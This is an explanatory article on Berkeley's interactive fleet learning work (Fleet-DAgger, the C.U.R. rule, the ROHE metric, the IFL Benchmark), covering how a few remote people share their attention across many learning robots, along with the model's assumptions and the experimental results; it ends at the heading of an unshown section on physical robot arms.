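# Interactive Fleet Learning: The 2023 BAIR Blog Post on Human Supervision of Robot Fleets

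## Robots that ask people for help, before 2022

Interactive fleet learning is a way to run and train many robots at once. The robots work on their own, a much smaller group of remote people takes over any that need help, and every robot learns from what those people do. Ryan Hoque, Ken Goldberg and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley presented the idea on the BAIR Blog, run by Berkeley's AI research lab, in a post whose web address dates it to 6 April 2023. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) had already presented the technical work behind it in *Fleet-DAgger* at the 2022 Conference on Robot Learning. The post's page was not available, so this account follows that paper and Hoque's dissertation, *Scalable Lifelong Imitation Learning for Robot Fleets* (2024).

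How a few people should divide their attention among many robots was a practical question by 2022. Hoque and colleagues name five companies whose robots already called on remote staff when they were at risk or stuck: Amazon, Nimble, Plus One, Waymo and Zoox. Their work ranged from warehouse orders to self-driving taxis. The robots in a fleet, in this sense, all run the same policy, the rule (usually a neural network) that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. Unlike robots in a swarm, they do not coordinate, and each works in its own surroundings.

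By 2022, researchers had spent a decade studying how one robot can learn from one person's corrections. Others, working mostly separately, had studied how an operator can supervise several robots that do not learn.

### Why recordings are not enough

The simplest way to teach a robot by example is behaviour cloning. A person controls the robot remotely (teleoperation) while a computer records each observation and the action the person chose, and a network then learns to reproduce those choices. Once the network is in control, a slightly wrong action leads to a situation slightly unlike any in the recordings, where the next action is more likely to be wrong, so errors build up. Distribution shift is the term for this mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the robot meets.

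*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quantifies how many mistakes an imitating policy can make under its own control. If the policy errs with probability ε per step in the situations the demonstrator visited, its expected number of mistakes over a task of T steps can reach T²ε, rather than about Tε. For a 1% error rate and a 100-step task, the bound is 100 mistakes rather than one, so it doesn't rule out a mistake at every step.

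More demonstrations do not always help. Ross and colleagues trained a controller to steer in a kart-racing game, using recordings of a human driving laps on a track floating in space. Extra laps brought no improvement because they were nearly identical and showed little about how to recover from mistakes. In a Mario game, the demonstrations came from a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned Mario would get stuck against obstacles because the demonstrations never showed how to get out of that position.

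Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the expert's answers in the places the learner goes:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let that policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Have the expert label each of those states with the correct action.
4. Add the new labels to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

In the general version, step 2 sometimes executes the expert's action, with a probability that shrinks each round. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart no longer fell off the track.

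DAgger also has a better theoretical guarantee than cloning. The performance gap between DAgger and the expert grows as uTε, with ε now measured on the states the learner itself reaches, so the gap is linear in the task length T as long as u stays small. Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the gap if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is small when the expert can recover within a few steps. If one mistake ruins the rest of the task, as a robot's fall might, u can grow with T and the advantage over cloning disappears.

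Recordings also miss many rare situations. Hoque stresses the "long tail" of real environments, the many different situations that are each unlikely to occur during training. DAgger only partly solves this problem, because an expert can't label a situation that no robot has met. A large fleet in daily use meets more of these situations, and each robot can learn from what happened to the others. But a company can hardly deploy a large fleet of unreliable robots to make them reliable. Hoque's solution is to deploy early and have people step in when the robots fail, with each intervention adding to the training data.

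### Who decides when a person steps in

DAgger is hard on human experts. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, observe that it requires a label for every state collected, which soon exhausts a human driver, and that people steer badly when the car does not respond to them. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, add that randomly switching control between the driver and the robot feels to the driver like a lag in the steering. Drivers adapt to the lag, and the robot then learns the adapted behaviour.

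Later methods therefore let a person take full control for a stretch, and the robot learns to copy the corrections. This is called interactive imitation learning. In HG-DAgger, which is human-gated, the person watches throughout and decides when to take over and when to let go. Kelly and colleagues tested it on a two-lane road with stationary cars, in simulation and in a real car with simulated obstacles. In simulation it learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, whose performance fluctuated in later rounds as the learner gained a larger share of control. Kelly and colleagues rule out the method wherever a person cannot quickly spot danger and react. It also needs one attentive person per robot, or nearly one.

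With robot-gated methods, a person doesn't have to watch the robot constantly. The system decides when to ask for help, so it needs some signal that it may be about to fail. The methods differ in which signal they use.

SafeDAgger, from Zhang and Cho, trains a second network, the safety policy, to predict from the observation alone whether the gap between the robot's action and the expert's will exceed a threshold. When it predicts a larger gap, the expert drives, and SafeDAgger adds only those difficult states to the training data. In a racing simulator, SafeDAgger needed far fewer expert labels than DAgger and produced more laps without a crash, although the expert was a rule-based program rather than a person.

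Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, argue that one fixed threshold cannot suit every state, because a large deviation from the expert's action is harmless in the open but dangerous beside a wall. They train several networks on the same task and treat the variance among their proposed actions as "doubt", which tends to be high in unfamiliar states. The robot may act only if its doubt is low and its action is close to the expert's. Checking the second condition requires an expert, and they state that they were not trying to save the expert's time within an episode. Measuring doubt requires no expert, and in their experiments doubt alone worked better than the action gap alone. Doubt is also the part that the 2022 fleet version kept.

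The Berkeley group's own early work deals with the time people lose to interruptions. With SafeDAgger, control tends to switch back and forth, and each time the person needs to stop other work and understand what the robot is doing. In *LazyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) calculate that if one switch takes L time units, ten takeovers of two actions each take 20L + 20 units, while two takeovers of ten actions each take 4L + 20. LazyDAgger calls for help on the same signal as SafeDAgger, but it returns control only when the actual gap between the person's action and the robot's, which the system can measure while the person is in control, falls below a stricter threshold. This makes takeovers fewer and longer. On three simulated locomotion tasks, LazyDAgger cut switches by 60% on average compared with SafeDAgger, and it did the same on a physical robot handling fabric.

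*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) has a robot ask for help when its state is either novel or risky. It measures novelty by the disagreement among an ensemble, as EnsembleDAgger does. It adds a learned estimate of risk, the chance that the robot will fail to finish the task from its present state. Hoque and colleagues included risk because a robot can easily fail even in some familiar states, such as when it is fitting a ring over a peg. The user sets a budget for requests, such as 1% of timesteps, and the system calculates its thresholds for asking from the states the robot has already visited.

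In simulation, the fully trained robot completed that ring-and-peg task alone in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger, 48 for LazyDAgger and 24 for SafeDAgger. Its training took more human labour than HG-DAgger's, about 44 human actions per episode compared with 20, so the method reduced interruptions but not total human work.

The same paper contains a small fleet experiment. Ten participants each supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game between calls for help. With ThriftyDAgger, the three robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, compared with 5.1 under LazyDAgger, and participants found 33 pairs of cards instead of 21. Under HG-DAgger, participants had to watch all three robots and did not play the card game, but the robots still completed only 5.1 tasks. This is good evidence that people do better when they are called than when they must keep watch,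 at least when one person supervises three robots. But a threshold only determines whether a robot needs help. When two robots called at once, one waited in a queue, and the method did not rank their needs.

### Operators of robots that do not learn

Research on human supervision of robots had already dealt with ranking robots' needs. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* gave the field its basic measure, fan-out, which is the number of robots one person can operate at once. It depends on how long a robot can go unattended before its performance drops too far (neglect time) and how long a person then needs to bring it back up (interaction time). A robot that runs for five minutes and then needs one minute of help leaves its operator time to help five others, so the fan-out is six. Real operators also lose time to waiting and to switching between robots. *Fan-Out Revisited*, by Perkins, Johnson and colleagues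 (2025), proposes a more accurate formula.

Fan-out gives the size of a team but not which robot to help next. One line of work borrowed from queueing theory and treated robots as customers waiting for service. In *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021) point out that robots differ from such customers because they can often finish their tasks without help, and helping a robot before it fails can be worthwhile.

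Their own model has several identical operators and a larger number of robots, each working through a series of tasks such as the waypoints of a delivery route. At any moment a robot is either normal or in a fault state, which it cannot leave without human help. They assume that each robot's chances of progress and of failure, with and without an operator, are known. In principle one could compute the best allocation of operators exactly, but the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of robots. Ten robots with ten states each have ten billion joint states.

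Dahiya and colleagues get around this by treating the problem as a restless bandit, a standard model for sharing a scarce resource among processes that keep changing whether or not they receive it. They give each robot a score called its Whittle index. If there were a fee for using an operator, the index would be the fee at which helping the robot in its present state was exactly as good as leaving it alone. Operators go to the robots with the highest indices. The method works only if raising the fee never makes it worth helping a robot that was better left alone at a lower fee, and much of the paper derives simple tests for this condition. The method does not guarantee the best allocation, but in simulation it came close and beat simpler rules that look only a step or two ahead. The computation it needs grows linearly with the number of robots.

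All of this assumes that a robot's ability stays the same over time. Hoque and colleagues found the same assumption in the vast majority of the work they reviewed on human-robot teams and queueing. When robots learn, the chances of success that Dahiya's method takes as given change with every policy update. Helping a robot also produces data it can learn from, a benefit the method leaves out.

### One operator, twelve robots

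The work closest to the 2022 paper, *Scaled Autonomy* (Swamy, Reddy and colleagues, 2019; published at a robotics conference in 2020), did include learning. Swamy and colleagues started from the observation that people choose well which robot to help when they have only a few to watch, but lose track as the number rises. So they recorded an operator's choices among four robots, fitted a model to those choices, and used it to choose among twelve.

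The model gives each robot i a score φ(sᵢ) that depends only on that robot's own state sᵢ, and assumes that the operator picks it with probability

P(i) = exp φ(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp φ(sⱼ)

so that higher-scoring robots are exponentially likelier choices. Because no score depends on the other robots, a model fitted on four carries over to any number. It also avoids a natural error. A plain classifier of "helped" and "not helped" states would learn that an ignored robot was fine, when perhaps another robot was simply worse off. In tests with a simulated operator, the comparative model's top choice matched the true one 79% of the time, and the classifier's only 32%.

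Twelve people then tried it on a navigation task in a video game. Every fifteen timesteps, the system switched them to the robot it judged they would have picked. In a pilot, the system only highlighted that robot, which confused people. The twelve robots together earned significantly more reward with this assistance than when participants chose for themselves. Swamy and colleagues also retrained the robots' policy on the actions people had taken during supervision. The policy from assisted sessions was only slightly better than the one from unassisted sessions, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.59). They suspect that switching every fifteen steps was too slow to gather enough informative examples.

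Another limit is that the approach can at best match the judgement the operator showed with four robots, and Hoque and colleagues doubt that one person can properly monitor and control even four. It also does not address how to divide work among several operators.

As far as Hoque and colleagues knew in 2022, no one had yet studied several people, many robots and a learning policy together. The combined problem is harder than its parts because a person helping one robot is unavailable to the others, and that person's corrections change the policy that all the robots run, which affects which robots will need help next.

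## The 2022 model of a supervised fleet and its rules for sharing attention

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts in steps. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given only the current state and action, and a reward for each step. Hoque and colleagues model a fleet as N of these processes running in parallel, one per robot. All N have the same states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, so the robots are identical and do the same kind of task, though each may start in a different state. The robots are not given the transition probabilities.

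The processes are independent, so the probability that the whole fleet moves from one joint state to another is the product of the individual robots' probabilities. The fleet's reward is the sum of the robots' rewards. The robots are connected only through their shared policy, a network whose weights θₜ change as the fleet learns.

A robot can reach a state where it has violated a constraint and can make no further progress, such as when a car is stuck at the roadside or a machine has damaged hardware. Only a person can resolve this, with a hard reset that takes t_R steps and returns the robot to a starting state. When a task ends normally, the robot can do a soft reset by itself.

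There are far fewer people (M) than robots, and each person can help one robot at a time. Like the robots, the people share a single policy, so any of them would do the same thing in a given state. A person assigned to a robot resets it if it is in a fault state and otherwise teleoperates it using the robot's own set of actions.

An allocation policy, ω, assigns people to robots. At each step it produces a table αᵗ of zeros and ones, with N rows for the robots and M columns for the people. A 1 in row i and column j means that person j is helping robot i. No row or column may contain more than one 1, so each robot has at most one helper and each person helps at most one robot. ω fills in the table using the state of every robot, the previous table, the type and duration of each intervention under way, and the robots' current policy. Dahiya and colleagues did not need the last input because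 their robots did not learn.

Each step of teleoperation produces a training example, which pairs the robot's state with the person's action. All the examples go into one common dataset D:

Dᵗ⁺¹ = Dᵗ ∪ {(sᵢᵗ, π_H(sᵢᵗ)) for every robot i that a person is teleoperating}

θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, Dᵗ⁺¹)

Here π_H is the human policy and f is the training update. In the 2022 algorithms, f is ordinary supervised learning on all the human data so far, as in DAgger, so a correction to one robot changes the policy of all N robots. The robots' own actions, even successful ones, are not added to D. A hard reset can put a fallen robot back to work but also adds nothing to D, so the allocation policy has to balance immediate work against later learning.

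### Return on human effort

To compare allocation policies, Hoque and colleagues use the return on human effort (ROHE):

ROHE = E[ (M/N) × Σₜ r̄(sᵗ, aᵗ) / (1 + Σₜ ‖αᵗ‖²_F) ]

The upper sum is the total reward of all the robots over the fleet's operating time T, which covers many attempts at the task. The lower sum is human time. The symbol ‖αᵗ‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of a table's entries. Since every entry here is 0 or 1, the squared norm equals the number of ones in the table, which is the number of people at work in that step. The added 1 prevents division by zero when nobody helps. E stands for the average over possible runs. The choice of ω affects those runs by determining when people act in place of the robots and which examples the robots learn from.

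If all M people work at every step, human time is M × T. Ignoring the 1 added to human time, ROHE is then (M/N) × reward / (M × T), which simplifies to reward / (N × T), the average reward per robot per step. When people work only part of the time, ROHE is that average divided by the fraction of time they work.

In the experiments, each completed task earns a reward of 1, and human time is measured in hundreds of steps. In an invented fleet with N = 100 and M = 10, the robots complete 800 tasks under one allocation policy, and people work for 20,000 steps, or 200 units. ROHE is 0.1 × 800 / 201, or about 0.40. Under a second policy, the robots complete 700 tasks with 10,000 steps of help, and ROHE is 0.1 × 700 / 101, or about 0.69. The second policy scores higher despite completing fewer tasks because it completes seven per hundred steps of help, while the first policy's additional 10,000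 steps add only one per hundred. Whether those 100 extra tasks are worth the labour depends on what a task earns and what an hour of work costs, which ROHE doesn't include.

The ratio can also mislead when people do very little. If the same fleet completed only 20 tasks and nobody helped, it would score 0.1 × 20 / 1 = 2.0, almost three times the better score above. Hoque and colleagues saw a milder case in one simulated task, where a rule that ranked robots by uncertainty alone had a much higher ROHE early on than their own algorithm, even though the robots completed very few tasks. They concluded that the rule must have triggered so few requests for help that the ratio became erratic. ROHE needs to be read alongside the number of tasks completed, which they also report, together with hard resets and idle time.

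ROHE doesn't count the time people spend waiting to be called. If an employer doubles the staff from ten to twenty, and the total hours of help and the number of completed tasks stay the same, M/N doubles and so does ROHE. This doesn't affect comparisons between rules for the same team, but it makes ROHE a poor guide to how many people to employ if they are paid by the shift.

ROHE also has no separate penalty for a fault. When a robot falls, the fleet loses the time spent on the reset and the work the robot misses. That may be reasonable for a robot that drops a cube, but not for a car that hits someone. Hoque and colleagues name minimising constraint violations as an alternative objective where safety is critical.

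### The Fleet-DAgger loop

Finding the allocation policy with the highest ROHE would require predicting how each correction will change the robots' later behaviour. Hoque and colleagues use simpler rules that aren't guaranteed to find it. Their Fleet-DAgger algorithms all run the same loop and differ in the priority function, which gives each robot a score of zero or more based on its own state and the current policy. As in Swamy and colleagues' model, a robot's score doesn't depend on how the others are doing.

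At every step, the loop runs as follows:

1. Score all the robots.
2. Keep each person whose intervention is unfinished where they are. A hard reset lasts t_R steps, and teleoperation lasts at least t_T steps.
3. Sort the other robots that have a score above zero, highest first.
4. Assign the free people to robots in that order.
5. Leave robots with a score of zero alone, even if some people have nothing to do.

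The people and robots then act, the new examples are added to the dataset, and the policy is updated before the next step. After a person has teleoperated a robot for t_T steps, the robot goes back into the sorted list. If it still ranks high enough, it continues to get help. In the published pseudocode the helper may be a different person, but this makes no difference because people in the model are identical and switching takes no time.

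The minimum time t_T prevents people from constantly switching back and forth between robots. Scores change at every step, so without a minimum a person could take over one robot, leave it a step later for another with a slightly higher score, and then return. But a long minimum keeps people with robots that no longer need help. Hoque and colleagues set both t_T and t_R to five steps in their main simulations.

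### Five priority rules

The simplest rule, Constraint, gives a score of 1 to robots in a fault state and 0 to the rest. People perform only hard resets, so the fleet gets no new examples and keeps the policy it learned from the initial demonstrations. Hoque and colleagues use it as a baseline for what a fleet can do without further learning.

Random gives every robot a random score at each step and sets scores below a threshold to zero. The threshold is chosen so that people would do about as much total work as under the paper's own algorithm. Comparing the two therefore tests whether it matters which robots get help, separately from how much help there is.

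Fleet-EnsembleDAgger adapts EnsembleDAgger's "doubt" signal, the disagreement among several networks trained on different subsets of the data. It ranks robots whose uncertainty is above a threshold first, from most to least uncertain, followed by robots in a fault state. Hoque and colleagues added faults to the original method's criteria because robots that nobody resets would have lowered the score. When a robot chooses from a short list of actions, as in the physical experiment, the researchers measure uncertainty by the entropy of a single network's output, which is how evenly it spreads probability over the actions.

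Fleet-ThriftyDAgger adapts ThriftyDAgger, in which a robot called a person when its situation was novel or it was likely to fail the task. Ranking a fleet requires a single number for each robot, so Hoque and colleagues put novelty and the chance of failure on a common scale, using running estimates of their means and standard deviations, and combine them in a weighted sum. Robots whose sum exceeds a threshold come first, followed by those in a fault state. A second network, trained beforehand on examples of success, estimates the chance of failure. The rule applies only to tasks with a definite goal.

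The paper's own algorithm, C.U.R., is named after its order of priorities: constraint violation, uncertainty, risk. It first helps robots in a fault state, because they accomplish nothing until someone resets them. Uncertain robots come next, since they have few examples to copy in their situation. Robots likely to violate a constraint soon come last, and for these a few steps of teleoperation may prevent a hard reset. Robots below both the uncertainty and the risk thresholds get no help unless they are in a fault state.

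The risk estimate requires examples of failure. Hoque and colleagues collected them by running the initial cloned policy in simulation for about 20,000 steps per task, which produced 376 violations for a walking humanoid but only 47 for a robot hand turning a cube. They trained a network to predict future violations, counting each one as a reward of 1 and everything else as 0, so its prediction of future reward served as an estimate of risk. Because violations were so rare, Hoque and colleagues filled a quarter of each training batch with them. The network continued to learn while the fleet operated.

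C.U.R. also has an opening period, which lasted 250 to 2,500 steps of a 10,000-step run, depending on the task. During this period, robots in a fault state score zero, so they stay idle while people teleoperate the others. The fleet gives up some early work for a better policy, because an untrained robot will probably fail again soon after a reset, while spending the same time on teaching improves every robot.

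### An allocation by hand

The invented fleet below has six walking robots and two people, both available. It uses thresholds of 0.05 for uncertainty and 0.5 for risk, the same values Hoque and colleagues used for their simulated walking robots.

| Robot | Condition | Uncertainty | Risk | C.U.R. rank in the opening period | C.U.R. rank afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fallen | – | – | No help | 1 |
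| 2 | Walking | 0.12 | 0.30 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Walking | 0.07 | 0.20 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | Walking | 0.02 | 0.80 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | Walking | 0.03 | 0.10 | No help | No help |
| 6 | Walking | 0.01 | 0.20 | No help | No help |

During the opening period, the two people take over robots 2 and 3. After five steps, they have added ten examples to the dataset, and robot 1 is still on the ground. After the opening period, one person resets robot 1 while the other teleoperates robot 2. Five steps now add only five examples, but robot 1 is running again.

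Suppose robot 4 falls two steps into this second allocation. It goes to the top of the list, but both people have to finish their five steps first. When they do, robot 1 is walking again. If robot 2 is now in a familiar state, with an uncertainty of 0.04 and low risk, one person resets robot 4 and the other takes over robot 3.

Robot 4's fall points to a weakness in C.U.R.'s ordering. Robot 4 had an estimated 80% risk of falling, but it ranked below robot 3, whose uncertainty was slightly over the threshold. C.U.R. does not weigh a large risk against a small uncertainty. Fleet-ThriftyDAgger can, because it uses a weighted sum, although the second quantity in that sum is the chance of failing the task rather than of falling.

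With the same six robots, Constraint would send one person to robot 1 and leave the other idle. Fleet-EnsembleDAgger would choose robots 2 and 3, as C.U.R. does in its opening period. The two differ when few robots are uncertain. If robot 3's uncertainty were only 0.04, Fleet-EnsembleDAgger would send the second person to reset robot 1, whereas C.U.R. in its opening period would send that person to robot 4.

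### The assumptions and their likely biases

Hoque and colleagues list the assumptions that limit their model. Most of these assumptions make a fleet look easier to supervise than a real one would be.

The model assumes that all supervisors act alike, so their examples never contradict one another. Real people may steer around an obstacle on different sides, and a network that averages their actions may steer straight into it. The model therefore probably overstates how much a fleet learns from each hour of help. *IIFL* (2023) later took up the problem of conflicting examples. The assumption also creates a smaller bias in the other direction, since a real dispatcher could send each robot the person who is best at its problem.

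When robots need help independently of one another, their requests are spread over time. Suppose that each of 100 robots needs help 5% of the time and that ten people are on duty. If the needs are independent, more than ten robots need help at once about 1% of the time. If the robots instead need help in groups of ten, at the same average rate, this happens about 9% of the time. The model includes no outside events that affect many robots at once, although a bad update to the shared policy can cause some simultaneous failures.

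One such event occurred in December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. The cars could treat these junctions as four-way stops but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation, and the surge in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. The model also excludes this possibility that one robot's delay will obstruct others. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, had already studied how to staff a remote support centre for driverless cars when requests come in batches, and found that batches greatly affect the centre's performance. Their batches came mainly from one car sending many possible future scenarios to many people, but they noted that bursts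 of requests and convoys of cars would have a similar effect.

In the model, a person understands a robot's situation as soon as they take over and can switch to another robot instantly. Hoque and colleagues counted switching time as part of a person's burden in LazyDAgger, but ROHE leaves it out and treats many short takeovers the same as a few long ones with the same total number of actions. This favours rules that move people between robots often, and the minimum time t_T only partly offsets this.

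The model assumes that every reset takes the same time, but setting a cube back in place takes moments, while repairing a damaged robot may take hours. Waits usually grow when jobs vary in length, even if the average stays the same, because one long job holds up everything behind it. The model therefore probably understates how long robots stand idle. It also likely overstates how well C.U.R. performs, since C.U.R. puts all faults first, even when a person could restart three other robots in the time one repair takes. A related simplification, not on the authors' list, is that the same M people do both the teleoperation and the resets, although someone at a remote desk can't lift a fallen robot.

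The model has no network delay. All the robots and people act in step, and messages arrive instantly. Hoque later reported 0.86 seconds of communication per step on the team's own four-arm setup. That hardly matters for pushing a block, which stays put between pushes, but a walking robot could fall in that time. For robotaxis, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives median one-way delays of about 150 milliseconds to staff in the United States and 250 to staff abroad. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, gives averages from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds among companies that supplied figures, with a longest worst case of 500. With 150 milliseconds each way, a car at 30 km/h travels 2.5 metres between sending an image and receiving the reply, even if the person responds instantly. The model thus overstates what teleoperation can do in fast tasks, where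 a last-moment rescue would be most useful.

In the 2022 model, all the robots share the same states and actions, which rules out learning across a mixed fleet. Hoque's dissertation describes a similar limit on the people, who must control a robot action by action, and suggests natural language as a more flexible kind of correction. The model may be too pessimistic about how long a person must spend on each robot. Waymo's remote staff answer specific questions and do not drive the cars. A person who can settle a problem with one short answer is free for the next robot much sooner than one who has to steer for at least t_T steps.

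## The benchmark and what the experiments found

Researchers need to test rules for sharing human attention under the same conditions to compare them. Hoque and colleagues knew of no common benchmark for interactive learning methods, so they built the IFL Benchmark and released it as open-source Python code. In his dissertation, Hoque writes that one aim of the benchmark is to compare new signals for when a robot should request help, since neural networks are still poor at estimating their own uncertainty.

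### Three simulated tasks

The benchmark runs on Isaac Gym, a simulator for robot learning that NVIDIA released in 2021. Isaac Gym runs both the physics and the training on a graphics processor (GPU), so a single GPU can simulate thousands of robots at once. Hoque and colleagues considered it impractical to simulate hundreds of learning robots without it.

| Task | What the robot does | Numbers describing its state | Numbers in each action | Fault state |
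|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Walks on two legs | 108 | 21 | Falls down |
| Anymal | Walks on four legs | 48 | 12 | Falls on its torso or knees |
| AllegroHand | Turns a cube with four fingers | 88 | 16 | Drops the cube |

In the two walking tasks, a robot succeeds if it completes an attempt without falling and earns at least 95% of the reward its supervisor would earn. An Anymal attempt lasts 2,500 steps, so a robot can succeed at most four times in a 10,000-step run. In AllegroHand, a robot succeeds each time it brings the cube to a target position, which can happen far more often. The numbers of successes are therefore not comparable between tasks.

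Users can replace three parts of the software: the agent, the supervisor and the allocation. The agent is the robots' policy and the method for training it. The supervisor can be a trained program, a planning program or an interface through which people control the robots. The allocation is the priority function that ranks the robots. The release includes an agent that learns by imitation, a supervisor program for the three tasks, and all five of the paper's priority rules. To add another rule, users only need to write a new priority function. They can change the size of the fleet or the team of supervisors from the command line.

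There are few public signs that the benchmark is being used. Its repository, BerkeleyAutomation's *Interactive Fleet Learning Benchmark* (2022), was last updated in May 2023. By March 2025 it had 36 stars (users' bookmarks), two forks (copies for separate development) and no open issues.

NVIDIA has since stopped supporting Isaac Gym, the simulator the benchmark runs on. The company's *Isaac Gym* web page labels the software deprecated and directs developers to Isaac Lab. People can still download Isaac Gym, but it does not run on some newer graphics cards. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Isaac Gym Preview 4 incompatible with RTX 5080 (Blackwell SM_120)*, the last release cannot run on that card and will not get an update. The component at fault is closed-source, so outsiders can't repair it. To use the benchmark on such hardware, someone would have to move it to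 Isaac Lab, which NVIDIA calls Isaac Gym's "natural successor" in *Isaac Lab* (2025).

### One hundred robots and ten supervisors

In the main experiments, ten supervisors oversaw 100 simulated robots for 10,000 steps. The supervisors were programs that Hoque and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a reward. Each fleet began with a policy cloned from 5,000 examples. A reset took five steps, and teleoperation lasted at least five. The results are averages over three runs with different random seeds, which is few for judging small differences.

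Hoque and colleagues tried to give the rules similar amounts of human help, and set Random's threshold for this purpose. Because Constraint never triggers teleoperation, they gave its robots extra demonstrations at the start, equal in number to the steps of human time that C.U.R. used on average over a whole run. They tested Fleet-ThriftyDAgger only in AllegroHand, the one task with a definite goal.

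The fleet completed more tasks under C.U.R. than under any other rule, in all three environments and throughout the run. C.U.R. also had the highest ROHE, which measures work done per unit of human time. On Humanoid and Anymal, it needed fewer hard resets than the other rules. The difference was greatest against Constraint, under which people kept restarting robots whose policy never improved. After the opening period, robots under C.U.R. spent almost no time waiting for a reset.

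When ROHE rose during a run, the fleet was getting more work from each additional hour of human help than from the average hour before it. Hoque and colleagues take this as evidence that the robots' policy was improving faster than human time was accumulating, and that the system was learning when to stop requesting help.

On AllegroHand, unlike the other tasks, C.U.R. had more resets than the other rules, and its lead in ROHE was smaller. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the task was too hard to learn in 10,000 steps, so a robot that got its cube back would soon drop it again. A robot waiting for a reset can't drop anything, so a rule that leaves robots waiting may record fewer resets while getting less work done.

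### Where the figure of 8.8 comes from

According to the paper's abstract, C.U.R. can achieve "up to 8.8x higher ROHE than baselines". The running text never repeats this number or specifies which rule, task or point in the run it applies to.

The 8.8 figure probably compares C.U.R. with Random or Fleet-EnsembleDAgger, on Humanoid or Anymal. The Constraint baseline is unlikely because the figure already appeared in an earlier version of the paper, in which Hoque and colleagues did not calculate ROHE for Constraint. C.U.R.'s lead was also relatively small in the physical experiment and on AllegroHand, the only task that included Fleet-ThriftyDAgger.

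The timing of the comparison also matters, because Hoque and colleagues measured ROHE at every step and the ratio can be erratic early in a run. Without knowing the step, a reader can't tell whether 8.8 reflects a lasting advantage or a brief peak. It is also the largest difference they found, not a typical one. C.U.R.'s consistent lead across three tasks is better evidence for it than this number.

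### Which parts of C.U.R. matter

C.U.R. combines three priorities with a special opening period. To test whether any one of these produced most of the benefit, Hoque and colleagues removed the opening period, then tried every combination of the three priorities without it. The complete rule had the most successes and the highest ROHE in all three tasks, except early in AllegroHand, where ranking by uncertainty alone had an inflated ROHE.

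This supports including all the parts, but the variants only removed priorities and did not reorder them. Fleet-EnsembleDAgger, which ranks uncertain robots ahead of fallen ones, comes closest to testing the order, but it also lacks the risk estimate and the opening period. The experiments therefore do not show whether a robot about to fall should rank above one that is slightly uncertain.

### What the robots could do without teachers

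The main results count all the work the fleet completed, including work done while a supervisor was in control. To find out what the robots themselves had learned, Hoque and colleagues ran the policies from the end of training for another 10,000 steps without teleoperation. The ten supervisors could still reset robots in a fault state.

In this test, C.U.R.'s policy did better on Humanoid and Anymal than those trained with the other rules and came close to the supervisor program's performance. On AllegroHand, it came second and remained far below the supervisor program. Hoque and colleagues conclude from this that 10,000 steps were not enough to learn the harder task.

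Yet C.U.R. had completed the most AllegroHand tasks during training. How it used human time may explain the difference, since resets produce no training examples. If each of the 100 hands dropped its cube once every 100 steps on average, the fleet would average one drop per step. At five steps per reset, resets would occupy an average of five of the ten supervisors. After its opening period, C.U.R. serves robots that need resets first, which would leave half the team to teach. A rule that gives those robots lower priority may complete fewer tasks but collect more examples.

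The choice of examples may also matter. C.U.R. collects them mainly when the robots are uncertain or at risk, so it may miss situations where they are confident but wrong. Hoque and colleagues did not test either explanation.

An allocation rule that works well during training may therefore not produce the best policy. A person who catches a robot just before it falls may save a whole attempt and raise ROHE, even if the policy already had many examples of that rescue. Teaching a robot that was in no danger may add nothing to that day's work but improve every robot later. The work completed with human help matters more to a company that expects to keep its remote staff, while the later test matters more to one that hopes to withdraw them. C.U.R. led on only two of the three tasks in that later test.

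### More people and longer interventions

Hoque and colleagues next varied the number of supervisors for the same 100 robots, using C.U.R. with teams of 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50. On Humanoid and Anymal, larger teams completed more tasks, but each increase helped less than the one before, and 50 supervisors did hardly any better than 25. ROHE was highest with ten. Hoque and colleagues infer that larger teams were giving help the robots did not need.

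ROHE's scaling factor, M/N, rises with the number of supervisors. This may be part of why ten supervisors scored better than one or five, but it cannot explain why they scored better than 25 or 50. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a very large team than against a small one.

In the experiment, a single supervisor was constantly busy with resets and could not keep up, so idle time was very high. At five steps per reset, one supervisor can perform at most 2,000 resets in 10,000 steps, or one per robot every 500 steps for a fleet of 100. If the robots fail more often, fallen robots accumulate and the supervisor never has time to teach them to fall less. On AllegroHand, by contrast, results looked much the same with any team of five or more supervisors.

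The experiments also tested minimum teleoperation lengths from 1 to 500 steps, and ROHE was highest at five. Supervisors gave back control too early when the minimum was one step, and at 20 or more they stayed with robots that no longer needed them while other robots waited. Very long interventions also produce less useful training data, because after a while the supervisor is demonstrating the task from states created by their own actions. The examples become more like the original recordings and contain less about the robot's mistakes.

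Five steps is unlikely to be the best minimum for real people because, unlike the simulated supervisors, they have to study a camera image before they can help.

As Hoque and colleagues raised the reset time from 1 to 500 steps, the fleet predictably completed fewer tasks and spent more time idle, and ROHE fell. The number of resets also fell, but only because the robots were idle for longer.

The number of training examples per update (256) and the number of policy updates per step (one) also made a large difference. Their effect depended on the numbers of robots and supervisors, so a comparison of allocation rules at one fleet size may not carry over to another unless these training settings are adjusted too.

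### Four real arms

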